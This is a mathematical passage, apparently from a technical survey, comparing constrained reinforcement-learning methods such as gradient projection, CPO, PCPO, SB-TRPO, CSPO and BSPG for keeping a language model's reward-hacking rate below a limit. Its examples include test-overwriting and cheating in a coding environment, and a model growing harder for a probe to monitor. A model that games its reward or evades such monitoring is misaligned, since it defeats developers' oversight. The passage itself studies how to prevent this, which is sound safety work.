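When u = (3, 1), the reward step would raise the cost by 1. Both projections remove the whole increase, while the penalty removes half of it. A penalty with λ = 1 would match the projections here, but not at the next update if u·c changed.

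When u = (3, −1), reward training is already lowering the cost. The one-sided rule keeps this improvement, but the two-sided rule removes it and also reduces the gain in reward. If u is the reward gradient, the first-order gain in reward from a step v is u·v, which is 10 for the original step and 9 for the projected one.

The projections do not depend on the units of the cost. If developers measure hacking in percentage points instead of fractions, c becomes a hundred times longer, but the factor ‖c‖² in the denominator cancels the change in scale, whereas a penalty with the same λ would become a hundred times stronger.

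Both formulas need a nonzero cost gradient, which can be a problem for rare behaviours. At Qwen3-4B's initial hacking rate of 0.09%, about 79% of batches of 256 answers contain no hacks, and the simplest estimate of c is then exactly zero. The danger is limited because such a batch also has no hacks to reward. But an update based on non-hacking answers can still change the hacking rate through shared parameters, and the projection would not detect the change.

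### Allowing some increase below the limit

The one-sided rule above works like a ratchet, since the cost can fall but never rise. With a limit of 1%, a policy that hacks in 0.5% of its answers could not move to 0.6%, even though the limit allows it. To permit this, let s = d − J_C(θ) be the slack, the distance left before the limit. The condition becomes v·c ≤ s, and the same derivation gives:

v = u − max(0, u·c − s) c / ‖c‖²

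With u = (3, 1) and c = (0, 1) as before, a slack of 2 leaves the step unchanged. A slack of 0.4 changes it to (3, 0.4), which uses exactly the available slack. If the policy is already 0.5 over the limit, s is −0.5 and the step becomes (3, −0.5), which brings the policy back to the limit. The rule can therefore both prevent and repair a violation. It would still leave a step of (3, −1) unchanged when s = −0.5, because that step lowers the cost by more than the required amount.

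The rule needs to check the step before training takes it. A 2007 method by Uchibe and Doya used gradient projection to enforce only the constraints that were already active. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) object in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that this method could not stop a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place. A policy just below its limit would take an unmodified reward step, which might carry it well past the limit.

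Developers can also let each update use only a fraction of the slack, by requiring v·c ≤ αs with α between 0 and 1. If the hacking rate is 0.5%, the limit is 1% and α is 0.1, the next update may raise the rate by at most 0.05 percentage points and the one after by 0.045, so the rate rises more slowly as it approaches the limit. This idea comes from *Control Barrier Function Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (2022). Its continuous-time method, the safe gradient flow, modifies ordinary gradient descent only when it risks violating the constraints. In continuous time, a policy that starts within the limit stays within it, and an initial violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt).

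One-sided projection can also be used outside training. In *PoSafeNet*, Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026) use the same formula to correct each of a robot's control commands before the robot carries it out. They handle several constraints by projecting onto one after another, and point out that the order can change the result.

The same thing happens with training updates. Suppose there are two costs, with gradients (0, 1) and (1, −1), no slack for either, and a reward step of (3, 1). Projecting for the first cost gives (3, 0), and then projecting for the second gives (1.5, 1.5), which raises the first cost again. The opposite order gives (2, 0), which raises the second cost. Repeatedly alternating between the two projections shrinks the step towards (0, 0), which is also the closest step to (3, 1) that raises neither cost. A single pass through the constraints therefore guarantees only that the last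 one is met, unless the geometry is favourable.

### Why a projected step can still raise the cost

The derivation treats the cost as a flat slope, but real costs curve. Suppose the cost is

J_C(θ) = θ₂ + ½θ₁²

and the policy is at the origin, exactly at a limit of zero. The gradient there is (0, 1). For a reward step of (0.3, 0.1), both projections give (0.3, 0), which should leave the cost unchanged. The actual cost afterwards is ½ × 0.3² = 0.045, so the policy is now over the limit.

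*CSPO* gives a general bound for this error. If the cost gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the true change in cost differs from v·c by at most (L/2)‖v‖². Here L is 1 and the bound is exactly 0.045. Halving the step cuts the error to a quarter, but the policy then needs two steps to cover a similar distance. Projecting again before the second half-step gives a final cost of about 0.021, slightly less than half the original error.

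These errors can add up. The rules without slack compare the cost only with its current value, so once the cost has drifted to 0.045, that becomes the new baseline. The version with slack corrects the drift at the next update, because s is now −0.045 and the step has to lower the cost by that amount, but by then the policy has already violated the limit.

Wang and Fazlyab (2025), in *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP*, show that smaller steps do not always solve the problem. If the allowed region is a disc and the current point is on its edge, a step along the tangent leaves the disc however short it is. Their remedy is to add a quadratic term to the condition:

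v·c ≤ αs − w‖v‖²

At the limit, where s is zero, any nonzero step now has to lower the cost to first order, so the step tilts into the allowed region. In the example above, with w = ½, the closest allowed step to (0.3, 0.1) is about (0.263, −0.035). This step lowers the true cost by 0.0006, so the policy stays within the limit, but it moves less in the first parameter.

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same correction in RL. When the reward step h·g would break the condition, their method replaces it with

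v = h/(1 + m) × (g − mc)

where g is the reward gradient, h the step size, and m a number of zero or more that the method calculates directly from the gradients and the slack. It therefore subtracts some of the cost gradient and also shortens the reward part of the step. With exact gradients and a small enough h, a safe policy stays safe. A related method, in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), adds a safety margin of this kind when the policy learns from episodes that other policies generated.

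The optimiser can introduce a separate error, because most neural networks train with Adam or a similar method that rescales the step for each parameter. Suppose c = (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1), which leaves the cost unchanged. If Adam halves the second coordinate, the step becomes (1, −0.5), which raises the cost by 0.5. Developers therefore need to project the step that the optimiser produces, not only the gradient.

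### Solving for the step inside a trust region

Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) chooses the reward step and the correction together. It first runs the current policy and records rewards and costs. From these it estimates each action's advantage, or how much more reward (or cost) the action leads to than the policy's average in that state. CPO uses the advantages to predict how a slightly different policy would perform.

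This prediction is reliable only if the new policy visits roughly the same states as the old one. CPO therefore keeps each update inside a trust region, which limits the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed, to a small number δ. For small steps, the problem becomes:

maximise g·v subject to v·c ≤ s and ½ vᵀHv ≤ δ

Here H is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to movement in each direction of parameter space. The solution has the form

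v = t H⁻¹(g − νc)

where ν is a Lagrange multiplier and t sets the length of the step. If the best reward step already satisfies the cost condition, ν is zero. CPO is therefore one-sided. It also computes ν from scratch at every update, whereas primal-dual training carries its multiplier over from one update to the next and can lag behind when the policy changes quickly.

CPO then checks the proposed step on the recorded data and shortens it until the estimated cost and the KL divergence are acceptable. This catches some of the errors from linearising the problem, but even the exact solution can exceed the limit by a bounded amount. To add a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues use a learned model to predict which safe states are likely to lead to unsafe ones, and add a term to the cost for those states.

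Sometimes the policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back. CPO then switches to a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows:

v = −√( 2δ / (cᵀH⁻¹c) ) H⁻¹c

### Taking the reward step first

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO), split the update into two parts. First they take the best reward step u inside the trust region, with no regard for the cost. Then they move to the closest point that satisfies the linearised limit:

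v = u − max(0, (u·c − s) / (cᵀM⁻¹c)) M⁻¹c

The matrix M defines what "closest" means. If M is the identity matrix, distance is the ordinary distance between parameter values, and the formula is the one-sided rule with slack. If M is the Fisher matrix H, distance measures the change in the policy's behaviour, and the correction makes larger changes to parameters that affect behaviour less. For example, suppose the correction has to lower the cost by 1, c is (1, 1), and H has diagonal entries 1 and 4. The ordinary projection subtracts (0.5, 0.5). The KL version subtracts (0.8, 0.2), because changing the second parameter alters behaviour more.

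To see how PCPO differs from CPO, suppose g = (3, 1), c = (0, 1), H is the identity matrix, and the trust region allows steps of length up to 1. PCPO's first step is then (0.95, 0.32).

| Position of the policy | CPO step | PCPO step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 below the limit | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.95, 0.32) |
| At the limit | (1, 0) | (0.95, 0) |
| 0.5 above the limit | (0.87, −0.5) | (0.95, −0.5) |
| 2 above the limit | (0, −1) | (0.95, −2) |

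At the limit, CPO earns slightly more reward than PCPO because it redirects the whole step along the limit, while PCPO only removes the part that would cross it. The difference is much larger in the bottom row, where CPO makes no reward step and needs two steps to return to the limit. PCPO combines its reward step with an attempted full return to the limit, but the resulting step has a length of about 2.2, more than twice what the trust region allows. The linear approximation may be inaccurate at that distance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis, where the worst-case loss of reward and the worst-case violation both grow with the size of the initial violation.

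PCPO seems preferable for small violations because it needs no separate recovery mode. CPO's cautious approach is easier to defend after a large violation, although developers could make PCPO similarly cautious by capping the length of its correction.

### When recovery never ends

CPO's recovery step can trap a policy if the limit is zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example with two decisions, adapted here for a coding model. The model first chooses whether to attempt a difficult exercise. If it does, it then either cheats, which has a cost, or works honestly, which earns the reward. The best policy always attempts the exercise and never cheats.

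Suppose the model starts by sometimes attempting exercises and sometimes cheating. Its cost is positive, so CPO lowers the cost as fast as it can. Cheating less and attempting fewer exercises both lower the cost. CPO never increases the number of attempts, because each extra attempt brings some chance of cheating. The trust region prevents any probability from falling to zero in one step, so the cost never reaches exactly zero. The model therefore stays in recovery mode, and its reward never exceeds what its initial rate of attempts would allow.

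This trap depends on the limit being zero. With a limit of 1%, recovery would end once the cheating rate fell to 1%, and the model could then attempt more exercises. But some developers want a limit of zero, and a model that avoids misbehaving by refusing to work would be of little use to them.

SB-TRPO asks for less at each update. It first calculates v_c, the step inside the trust region that lowers the cost most, and v_r, the step that raises the reward most. It then requires the update to achieve at least a fraction β of the largest possible cut in cost. If v_r does not achieve this by itself, the method mixes the two steps:

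v = (1 − μ) v_r + μ v_c

The method chooses the smallest μ that gives the required cut. If β is 1, its ideal version becomes CPO with a limit of zero. A smaller β leaves room to reduce cheating without also reducing attempts. In problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal update with β below 1 converges to the lowest achievable cost and the best reward available at that cost.

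The practical method is less efficient than the ideal one when reward and cost conflict directly. With g = (3, 1), c = (0, 1) and a trust region of length 1, the best cost-reducing step is (0, −1). For β = 0.75, the value Wagner and colleagues used in their main experiments, the mixture is about (0.18, −0.75). To first order, this lowers the reward by 0.21. The best step with the same cut in cost is (0.66, −0.75), which raises the reward by 1.23. Wagner and colleagues chose the mixture because the exact solution is numerically fragile for large networks. Their guarantee that the reward will rise applies only when the cost-reducing step does not itself lower the reward, and here it does.

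The condition may hold more often in practice. On a simulated driving task, the angle between SB-TRPO's updates and the reward gradient was mostly 60 to 70 degrees, so the updates also improved the reward. CPO's updates were mostly at 90 degrees or more, which suggests it spent much of its training in recovery mode. The direct conflict is more relevant to reward hacking, because the unwanted behaviour earns reward.

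SB-TRPO also cannot use a positive cost limit directly. It requires every update to reduce the cost further until the cost gradient vanishes, so it suits behaviours that developers want to eliminate, not those they would tolerate up to some level.

### Correcting a violation after it happens

CSPO combines primal-dual training with a correction that acts only above the limit. It starts with the shortest step that would remove a violation:

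v = −(J_C − d) c / ‖c‖²

The length of this step is (J_C − d)/‖c‖. If a policy hacks in 3% of its answers and the limit is 1%, the violation is 0.02. With a cost gradient of length 1, the policy has to move 0.02 to return to the limit. With a gradient of length 0.1, it has to move 0.2, because the cost changes more slowly. By contrast, an ordinary Lagrange multiplier multiplies c, so its correction is larger where the cost is steeper.

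Removing the entire violation in one step can be too aggressive when the gradients are noisy, so CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α. It also keeps the usual Lagrange multiplier λ, so the total weight on the cost gradient is

λ + α max(0, J_C − d) / ‖c‖²

plus a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. At or below the limit, the second term is zero and CSPO is ordinary primal-dual training. The correction therefore does not change which policies satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum.

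The one-sided projection rule depends on u·c, the effect the reward step would have on the cost, whereas CSPO's correction depends only on the current violation. Suppose the policy is at the limit, λ is zero and the reward step is (3, 1). The one-sided rule changes the step to (3, 0), while CSPO takes the full step and starts correcting the violation at the next update.

CSPO also applies its correction through the training loss rather than as a separate step. It adds a term whose gradient equals the correction, so the learning rate scales the correction down along with the reward gradient. Just above the limit, the violation is small and the reward gradient can outweigh the correction. The paper's analysis guarantees a fall in cost only when the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/α. Near the limit, enforcing the constraint still depends mostly on λ. CSPO is best seen as a way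 to recover faster from violations, and developers who want to prevent them need an additional method.

### Steering to the limit from both sides

Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG) is a two-sided method with a target. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first remove the part of the reward gradient that would change the cost, and then add a pull towards the limit:

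v = u − (u·c) c / ‖c‖² + ρ s c / ‖c‖

ρ sets the strength of the pull. When the cost is above the limit, the slack s is negative and the last term lowers the cost, and when the cost is below the limit, s is positive and the term raises it. The pull weakens as the cost approaches the limit and is zero at the limit.

BSPG therefore differs from plain two-sided projection, which would hold a policy at whatever cost it already had. Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to d, whether it starts above or below d, if the gradients are exact, the step sizes shrink suitably and the cost gradient never vanishes. The proof does not cover their practical version, which estimates the slack with a neural network and normalises the gradients.

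The method also has an interpretation as a penalty. Collecting the terms in c gives v = u − λc, with

λ = (u·c) / ‖c‖² − ρs / ‖c‖

BSPG's multiplier λ can be negative, unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier for an inequality. For example, if c = (0, 1), u = (3, −1), s = 0.5 and ρ = 1, then λ is −1.5, so training rewards the policy for each unit of cost. The update becomes (3, 0.5). The reward step would have reduced the unwanted behaviour, but BSPG increases it.

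With the same slack, the one-sided rule leaves a reward step of (3, −1) unchanged, but both methods change (3, 1) to (3, 0.5). Their results differ most when reducing the behaviour would increase reward.

### When two-sidedness helps and when it does harm

The reason to steer up to the limit from below is that the best policy is often at the limit. Fan and colleagues prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit d, then every constrained optimum has a cost of exactly d. If an optimal policy had a cost below d, mixing it with a small amount of the unconstrained best policy, which has more reward, would raise the reward and still keep the cost within the limit, so the original policy would not have been optimal.

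The shortcut example fits this pattern. The theorem covers all possible policies, so for a neural network it holds only if the network can represent one of the optimal ones.

This result is more about where training should end than how it should get there. If following the reward gradient increases the behaviour, a one-sided method with slack also lets the policy rise to the limit, and the extra pull in BSPG only makes it rise faster. If following the reward gradient reduces the behaviour, the pull works against the reward. Fan and colleagues state the local version of this condition, which is that unused slack can become extra reward when the reward and cost gradients point in broadly the same direction. They justify the pull by arguing that other methods often stop well below the limit. Their evidence is a single simulated navigation task, with two other algorithms for comparison.

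Fan and colleagues' convergence theorem guarantees a solution to the original problem only if BSPG's end point is also a local maximum among all policies within the limit. This condition is essential because the end point does not always meet it. If the limit is 30% but the reward peaks when the cost is 20%, a one-sided method can settle at 20%, while BSPG continues to 30% and loses reward on the way.

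Two-sided steering is therefore reasonable when the constrained quantity is a budget, such as battery charge or motor torque, when the limit binds at the optimum, and when the reward captures everything the developers value. A robot that uses all of its permitted torque has done nothing wrong. An equality constraint can also make sense for a quantity that developers want training to leave unchanged. For example, they may monitor a model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. If the probe's score falls, the model may have become harder to monitor rather than better behaved.

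Reward hacking is different, because developers would prefer none. With a 1% limit in the coding environment, BSPG would push Qwen3-4B's hacking rate up from its very low starting point towards 1%, even in updates where the reward did not encourage hacking.

Plain two-sided projection does not push the rate up, but it blocks improvement, including improvement from a penalty. A penalty changes the reward step from u to u − λc. The added part lies entirely along c, so the projection removes all of it:

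(u − λc) − ((u − λc)·c) c / ‖c‖² = u − (u·c) c / ‖c‖²

Developers who want both a limit on a behaviour and a mild preference for less of it cannot get this by adding a penalty before a two-sided projection, however large λ is. With a one-sided projection, the penalty takes effect once λ is large enough for the step to lower the cost. For example, if u = (3, 1) and c = (0, 1), a penalty with λ = 1.5 gives the step (3, −0.5), which the one-sided projection leaves unchanged.

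## What can be guaranteed while training is still running

CPO and other projection methods rely on local approximations of the cost, so a policy can exceed the limit even when the update is calculated exactly. Theorists have bounded how large the violation can be after a single update and in total over a whole run. Some methods provably keep every policy within the limit, but the proofs need assumptions that are hard to satisfy with a large network.

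### How far one CPO update can overshoot

CPO predicts the cost of a new policy using states that the old policy visited. Achiam and colleagues bound the error this causes. If the update problem has a solution and CPO solves it exactly, the next policy satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here d is the limit, γ is the discount factor and δ is the size of the trust region. In each state, the actions the new policy would choose have an average cost advantage under the old policy, and ε_C is the largest absolute value of this average across all states.

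The square root comes from converting the KL divergence into a change in action probabilities. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because costs add up over roughly that many steps, and the other appears because changing an action also changes which states come later.

Suppose each unsafe step costs 1, δ is 0.01 and ε_C is 0.1:

| Discount factor γ | Overshoot the bound allows | Highest cost any policy could have |
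|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 563 | 200 |

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the bound allows a higher cost than any policy could reach, so it does not rule out any policy. Reducing the allowed overshoot to 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that never exceeds the cost limit, because it adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing the total with the limit. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 1, this update could move only about 1/140 as far as the trust region allows, even if the predicted cost did not rise at all. They expected such steps to be too small in practice, so they designed CPO as an approximation of this update. They write that CPO "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", but this describes the exact update better than the algorithm they tested.

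The overshoot does not accumulate, because the bound starts from d and not from the previous policy's cost. But if a policy lands so far above the limit that the update problem has no solution, CPO switches to its recovery step and the theorem no longer applies. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* derives a similar bound for a stricter constraint and notes that neither its bound nor CPO's covers errors in estimating advantages and costs from sampled episodes.

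The bound is much tighter for a language model that gives one answer per episode. If the whole answer counts as one action, there are no later states, so γ is effectively zero and the overshoot disappears. Because the old and new policies face the same prompts, the predicted cost is exact apart from linearisation and sampling errors. The bound does not improve in this way for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in an episode.

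### How safe policies hide unsafe ones

Theorems about a whole run usually bound a sum over K policies. Strong violation counts only the excesses over the limit, but many theorems cover only weak violation, which adds up the signed differences:

weak violation = Σ ( J_C(π_k) − d )

Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the cost alternates between 0.1 and 0.5 from one update to the next. Each safe policy adds −0.2 to the weak violation and each unsafe one adds 0.2, so the weak violation is zero after 100 updates. The strong violation counts only the 50 unsafe policies, so it is 50 × 0.2 = 10.

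In the shortcut example, where the reward equals the share of shortcuts, this sequence also earns an average reward of 0.3, the most the limit allows. Its regret, the total reward lost compared with the best allowed policy, is therefore also zero. Müller, Alatur and colleagues warn in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) that an algorithm can achieve this perfect score while being unsafe in every second episode.

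Primal-dual training can produce such a sequence by itself. Let p be the share of shortcuts, and suppose each update adds η(1 − λ) to the log-odds of a shortcut, log(p/(1 − p)), and η(p − 0.3) to the multiplier λ. Training starts with p = 0.5 and λ = 0. At first λ is too low to deter shortcuts, so p climbs to about 80% by the time λ reaches 1. The multiplier keeps rising until p falls back to 30%. By then λ is far too high, so p keeps falling, to about 2%. If η is very small, p keeps cycling between 2% and 80%, with a long-run average of exactly 30%. Reducing η further slows the cycle but doesn't make the swings smaller.

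Müller and colleagues saw the same pattern in a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. Ordinary primal-dual training kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. A higher learning rate made the oscillations faster but did not change their size.

### Which results rule out cancellation

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) drew attention to this problem in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, calling it "error cancellations". They analysed agents that learn an unknown CMDP with finitely many states and actions, choosing a new policy for each episode. Two of their algorithms solve a linear program before every episode. Their strong violation grows no faster than √K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. The dual and primal-dual algorithms need much less computation, but their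 √K bound covers only weak violation. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) likewise bounds the average violation of a primal-dual method, provided the cap on the multiplier is above λ*.

Efroni and colleagues left open whether a primal-dual method could do better. Müller and colleagues showed that it can, by adding two terms to the Lagrangian: an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term in the multiplier, both with weight τ. The multiplier update becomes

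λ_new = (1 − ητ)λ + η( J_C − d )

with λ kept between zero and a cap. The factor 1 − ητ works like friction and damps the oscillations. It also moves the point where training settles, because λ stops changing when J_C − d = τλ, slightly above the limit. In the shortcut example, τ = 0.1 leads to 40% shortcuts and τ = 0.01 to 31%. A smaller τ brings the policy closer to the limit but weakens the damping. Developers can compensate for the shift by setting a slightly stricter limit.

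In the theorem, τ shrinks as the planned number of episodes grows, and strong violation grows no faster than K^0.93, so the guaranteed average violation per episode falls extremely slowly. If the constant in front of the bound is 1 and developers want at most 2% of policies to exceed the limit by 0.05 or more, a √K bound would guarantee this after a million episodes, while the K^0.93 bound would need more than 10⁴². Müller and colleagues got much better results in simulation than the theorem guarantees, but with settings they tuned by experiment. With the theorem's settings, the benefit took many episodes to appear.

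Later the same year, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, brought the primal-dual bound down to √K. Their multiplier takes only two values. It is zero when the policy could plausibly be within the limit, given the data so far, and (L + 1)/ρ when it could not, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the Slater margin. If the costs were known exactly, the penalty would be

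((L + 1)/ρ) × max( 0, J_C − d )

This is the rectified penalty, with a weight large enough to make it exact. It gives no credit for safe policies, so they cannot offset unsafe ones. The drawback is that the algorithm requires the value of ρ in advance.

Stradi and colleagues, who study rewards and constraints that change during training, also use a Lagrangian that penalises only positive violations. They prove a bound of √K + C, where C is the sum over episodes of how far the average rewards or costs are from a fixed reference. The method can be run without knowing C, because it runs several copies of an algorithm with different guesses of C and learns which copy to follow. But if the costs keep shifting by a fixed amount, C grows in proportion to K and the average excess may never shrink. Mannor and colleagues showed in 2009 that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case while keeping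 regret low. Developers who change the tasks or replace a monitor mid-run would face this problem.

### The average policy and the last policy

A bound on weak violation is still useful to developers who save every policy and choose one at random for each episode, because this mixture comes close to meeting the limit. The mixture averages behaviour, not parameters, so developers cannot replace it with a single network with the averaged weights. If they keep only the last policy, the bound provides almost no information about it. In the oscillating example, the last policy might take the shortcut 2% or 80% of the time, depending on when training stops.

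Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the current policy's violation and loss of reward both shrink to zero. It implies that strong violation grows more slowly than K, but the reverse is not true. If the policy exceeds the limit by 0.2 only at updates 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the strong violation is about 0.2√K, but the violations never stop.

Müller and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for any number of constraints, assuming that training can calculate each policy's expected reward and cost exactly. The number of updates in their theorem grows as 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many updates.

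None of these results rules out violations early in training. Müller and colleagues argue that nothing could without further assumptions, since an agent that knows nothing about an action cannot tell that it is unsafe before trying it. Methods designed to keep the agent within the limit throughout training usually avoid this problem by starting from a policy that is already safe.

### A separate limit for each state

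CPO limits the predicted cost averaged over the old policy's states, and the new policy may visit different ones. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, avoid this problem by limiting the increase in every state. They start from a safe baseline policy π_B. Let Q(x, a) be the expected future cost of taking action a in state x and then following the baseline. In its simplest form, their condition for the new policy π is

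Σ_a ( π(a|x) − π_B(a|x) ) Q(x, a) ≤ (1 − γ)( d − J_C(π_B) )  for every state x

Suppose the limit is 10, the baseline has an expected cost of 6, and γ is 0.99. The right-hand side is then 0.04. Each step can add at most 0.04 to the expected cost before discounting, and the discount weights of all the steps sum to 100, so the new policy's expected cost is at most 6 + 4 = 10, whichever states it visits. The new policy becomes the baseline for the next update. The method is named after Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove a system is stable. Here the function assigns each state a budget for future cost.

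Spreading the slack evenly can reduce the reward. A state where a riskier action would be valuable gets an allowance of only 0.04, even if the policy needs none in other states. The method also needs an accurate Q in every state, and Chow and colleagues claim safety during training only if errors in the networks that estimate Q are ignored.

A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so one version of the method averages the condition over sampled states. Chow and colleagues show that this produces the same constraint as CPO, so it no longer protects individual states. Another version keeps a condition for each state and corrects every action before the robot takes it, using a linear approximation of the cost. In their simulated robot-navigation task, all the methods tested ended above the limit.

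Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, build each state's condition from the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come. They prove that a safe policy stays safe if its action probabilities in each state change by no more than

( d − J_C(π_k) ) / ( 2 c_max T² )

where c_max is the highest cost of one step and T is the length of an episode. The change is measured in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. For an episode of 100 steps with c_max = 1 and a slack of 1, the allowed change is 0.005 percentage points. The small step does most of the work in this theorem, because an update of this size could not use up the slack in any direction. As the policy approaches the limit, the allowed change shrinks to zero. Satija and colleagues also note that their conditions are stricter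 than the original limit, so the final policy may earn less than the best safe one, and they leave the size of this loss as an open question.

### Barriers at the limit

Interior-point methods add a term to the reward that falls towards minus infinity as the policy approaches the limit. The standard choice is a logarithm:

maximise J_R(π) + μ log( d − J_C(π) )

In the shortcut example, the best share of shortcuts is 0.3 − μ. With μ = 0.01, the model takes the shortcut 29% of the time, so the barrier lowers the reward by 0.01.

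The barrier has the same gradient as a penalty with weight μ/(d − J_C). With μ = 0.01, this weight is 0.1 when the model takes the shortcut 20% of the time, 1 at 29%, and 10 at 29.9%. The weight therefore rises automatically as the model approaches the limit, but never falls to zero when the model is well below it.

Training has to start strictly within the limit, because the logarithm is undefined at or above it. The barrier also can't stop a large step. At 20% shortcuts, the combined slope is 0.9, so a step size of 0.2 takes the policy to 38% in one update. Steps need to be especially small near the limit, where the slope changes fastest.

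Sampling noise can cause the same failure even when the policy is safe. Suppose the limit on hacking is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%. About 14% of batches of 256 answers will contain three or more hacks, which puts the estimated rate above the limit and leaves the logarithm undefined. Developers would need larger batches or a fallback rule.

*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* reviews IPO, a deep-RL method of this type. According to the paper, IPO guarantees safety during training, but it assumes a safe initial policy and comes with no convergence analysis.

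### What safe gradient flow needs from the data

Robust Safe Gradient Flow, the method that paper proposes, uses the same kind of quadratic margin, w‖v‖², as Wang and Fazlyab's. Its continuous-time safety proof assumes that the costs are smooth and the constraints meet some regularity conditions. With finite steps, the margin must also outweigh the error from curvature, so the theorem requires w > L/2, where L is the maximum rate at which the cost gradient can change.

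The paper also calculates how many episodes are enough to keep the next policy safe. If all the episodes come from the current policy, the stricter of its two conditions is

N ≥ ( 2nψ² / M² ) log( 2n / q )

where n is the number of parameters, ψ is an upper bound on any single component of the cost gradient estimated from one episode, M is the room for error that the step leaves, and q is the allowed probability of a bad estimate. M is smaller when the policy is close to the limit.

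For a model with four billion parameters, the formula gives about 260 billion episodes per update if ψ is no larger than M and developers want 95% confidence over 400 updates. The true requirement is probably far lower, because the proof controls the gradient error in every parameter, while only the error along the step affects the cost. But even a millionth of 260 billion episodes would be about a thousand times the 256 answers per update that Wong, Engels and Nanda used in their coding experiment.

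Reusing old episodes could save data. The algorithm reweights each one by how likely the current policy would have been to take the same actions, which requires every action to have a probability above some minimum ν in every state. The worst-case error grows as 1/ν^T for an episode of T actions. With ν = 0.01 and ten actions, this factor is 10²⁰. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, so its ν would be much smaller.

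The method doesn't have to give up reward permanently. If the estimates become more accurate over time and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, it converges to a policy that satisfies the first-order conditions of the original constrained problem. As long as M remains positive, it can also correct a small violation in a single update with high probability.

### Which assumptions hold for a large language model

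The coding environment is a relatively easy test for these theorems, since Qwen3-4B starts with a hacking rate of 0.09% and hidden tests measure the cost reliably. With a limit of 1%, the main assumptions fare as follows:

| Assumption | Results that need it | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy is strictly within the limit | Most primal-dual bounds | Yes |
| Training starts within the limit | Lyapunov and barrier methods | Yes, but not for a habit the model already has |
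| There are few enough states to visit each one often | Bounds on strong violation | No |
| Training solves each update exactly | CPO's bound | No, because CPO linearises the problem |
| Developers know how fast the cost gradient can change | Safe gradient flow in finite steps | No, they would have to guess |
| Estimates of the cost gradient are accurate | Safe gradient flow with sampled data | Not with 256 answers per update |

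The number of states is the biggest obstacle to applying the results on strong violation to language models. The algorithms in these theorems learn by counting visits to each state, but a language model's state includes all the text so far, and the model rarely produces the same long text twice. Even for a small problem with 1,000 states, ten actions and ten steps per episode, the √K bound of Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues guarantees an average excess of at most 1 only after about 10¹³ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The highest possible cost in this problem is 10.

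Developers can get a useful guarantee for each policy, without any of these assumptions about the network, by testing it before accepting it. Suppose they sample 2,000 new answers after each update and keep the new policy only if at most five are hacks. A policy with a true hacking rate of 1% or more would pass with a probability of at most 0.00007, so the chance of ever accepting such a policy over 400 candidates is less than 3%. A policy with a true hacking rate of 0.09% would pass about 99% of the time.

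Testing takes about eight times as many answers as training in this case, and a policy just below the limit would often fail the test. The candidate also has to run before anyone knows whether it is safe, so an agent with tools needs to be tested in an isolated environment. The guarantee covers only hacks that the test can detect, on tasks like those in the sample.

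## What a limit guarantees when the cost is only estimated

Hidden tests show whether a program works, so developers can measure test-overwriting almost perfectly. No such test exists for flattery or harmful advice, so developers usually train a cost model on labelled examples and limit the cost it predicts. This limit controls the true cost only if the cost model is accurate, and RL training can make it less accurate.

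### Three sources of error

Let Ĉ be the learned cost model and J_Ĉ(π) its average output under a policy π. The difference e(π) = J_C(π) − J_Ĉ(π) is the amount by which the model underestimates the true cost. Developers see only m, the average of Ĉ over a sample of outputs. If π₀ is the policy that produced the labelled examples, the true cost of a later policy π is exactly

J_C(π) = m + ( J_Ĉ(π) − m ) + e(π₀) + ( e(π) − e(π₀) )

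The first bracket is the sampling error, which would exist even if the cost were known. It shrinks as the number of outputs, n, grows. For costs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality keeps it below √( log(1/δ) / 2n ) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 4,000 outputs and 95% confidence, this bound is 1.9 percentage points.

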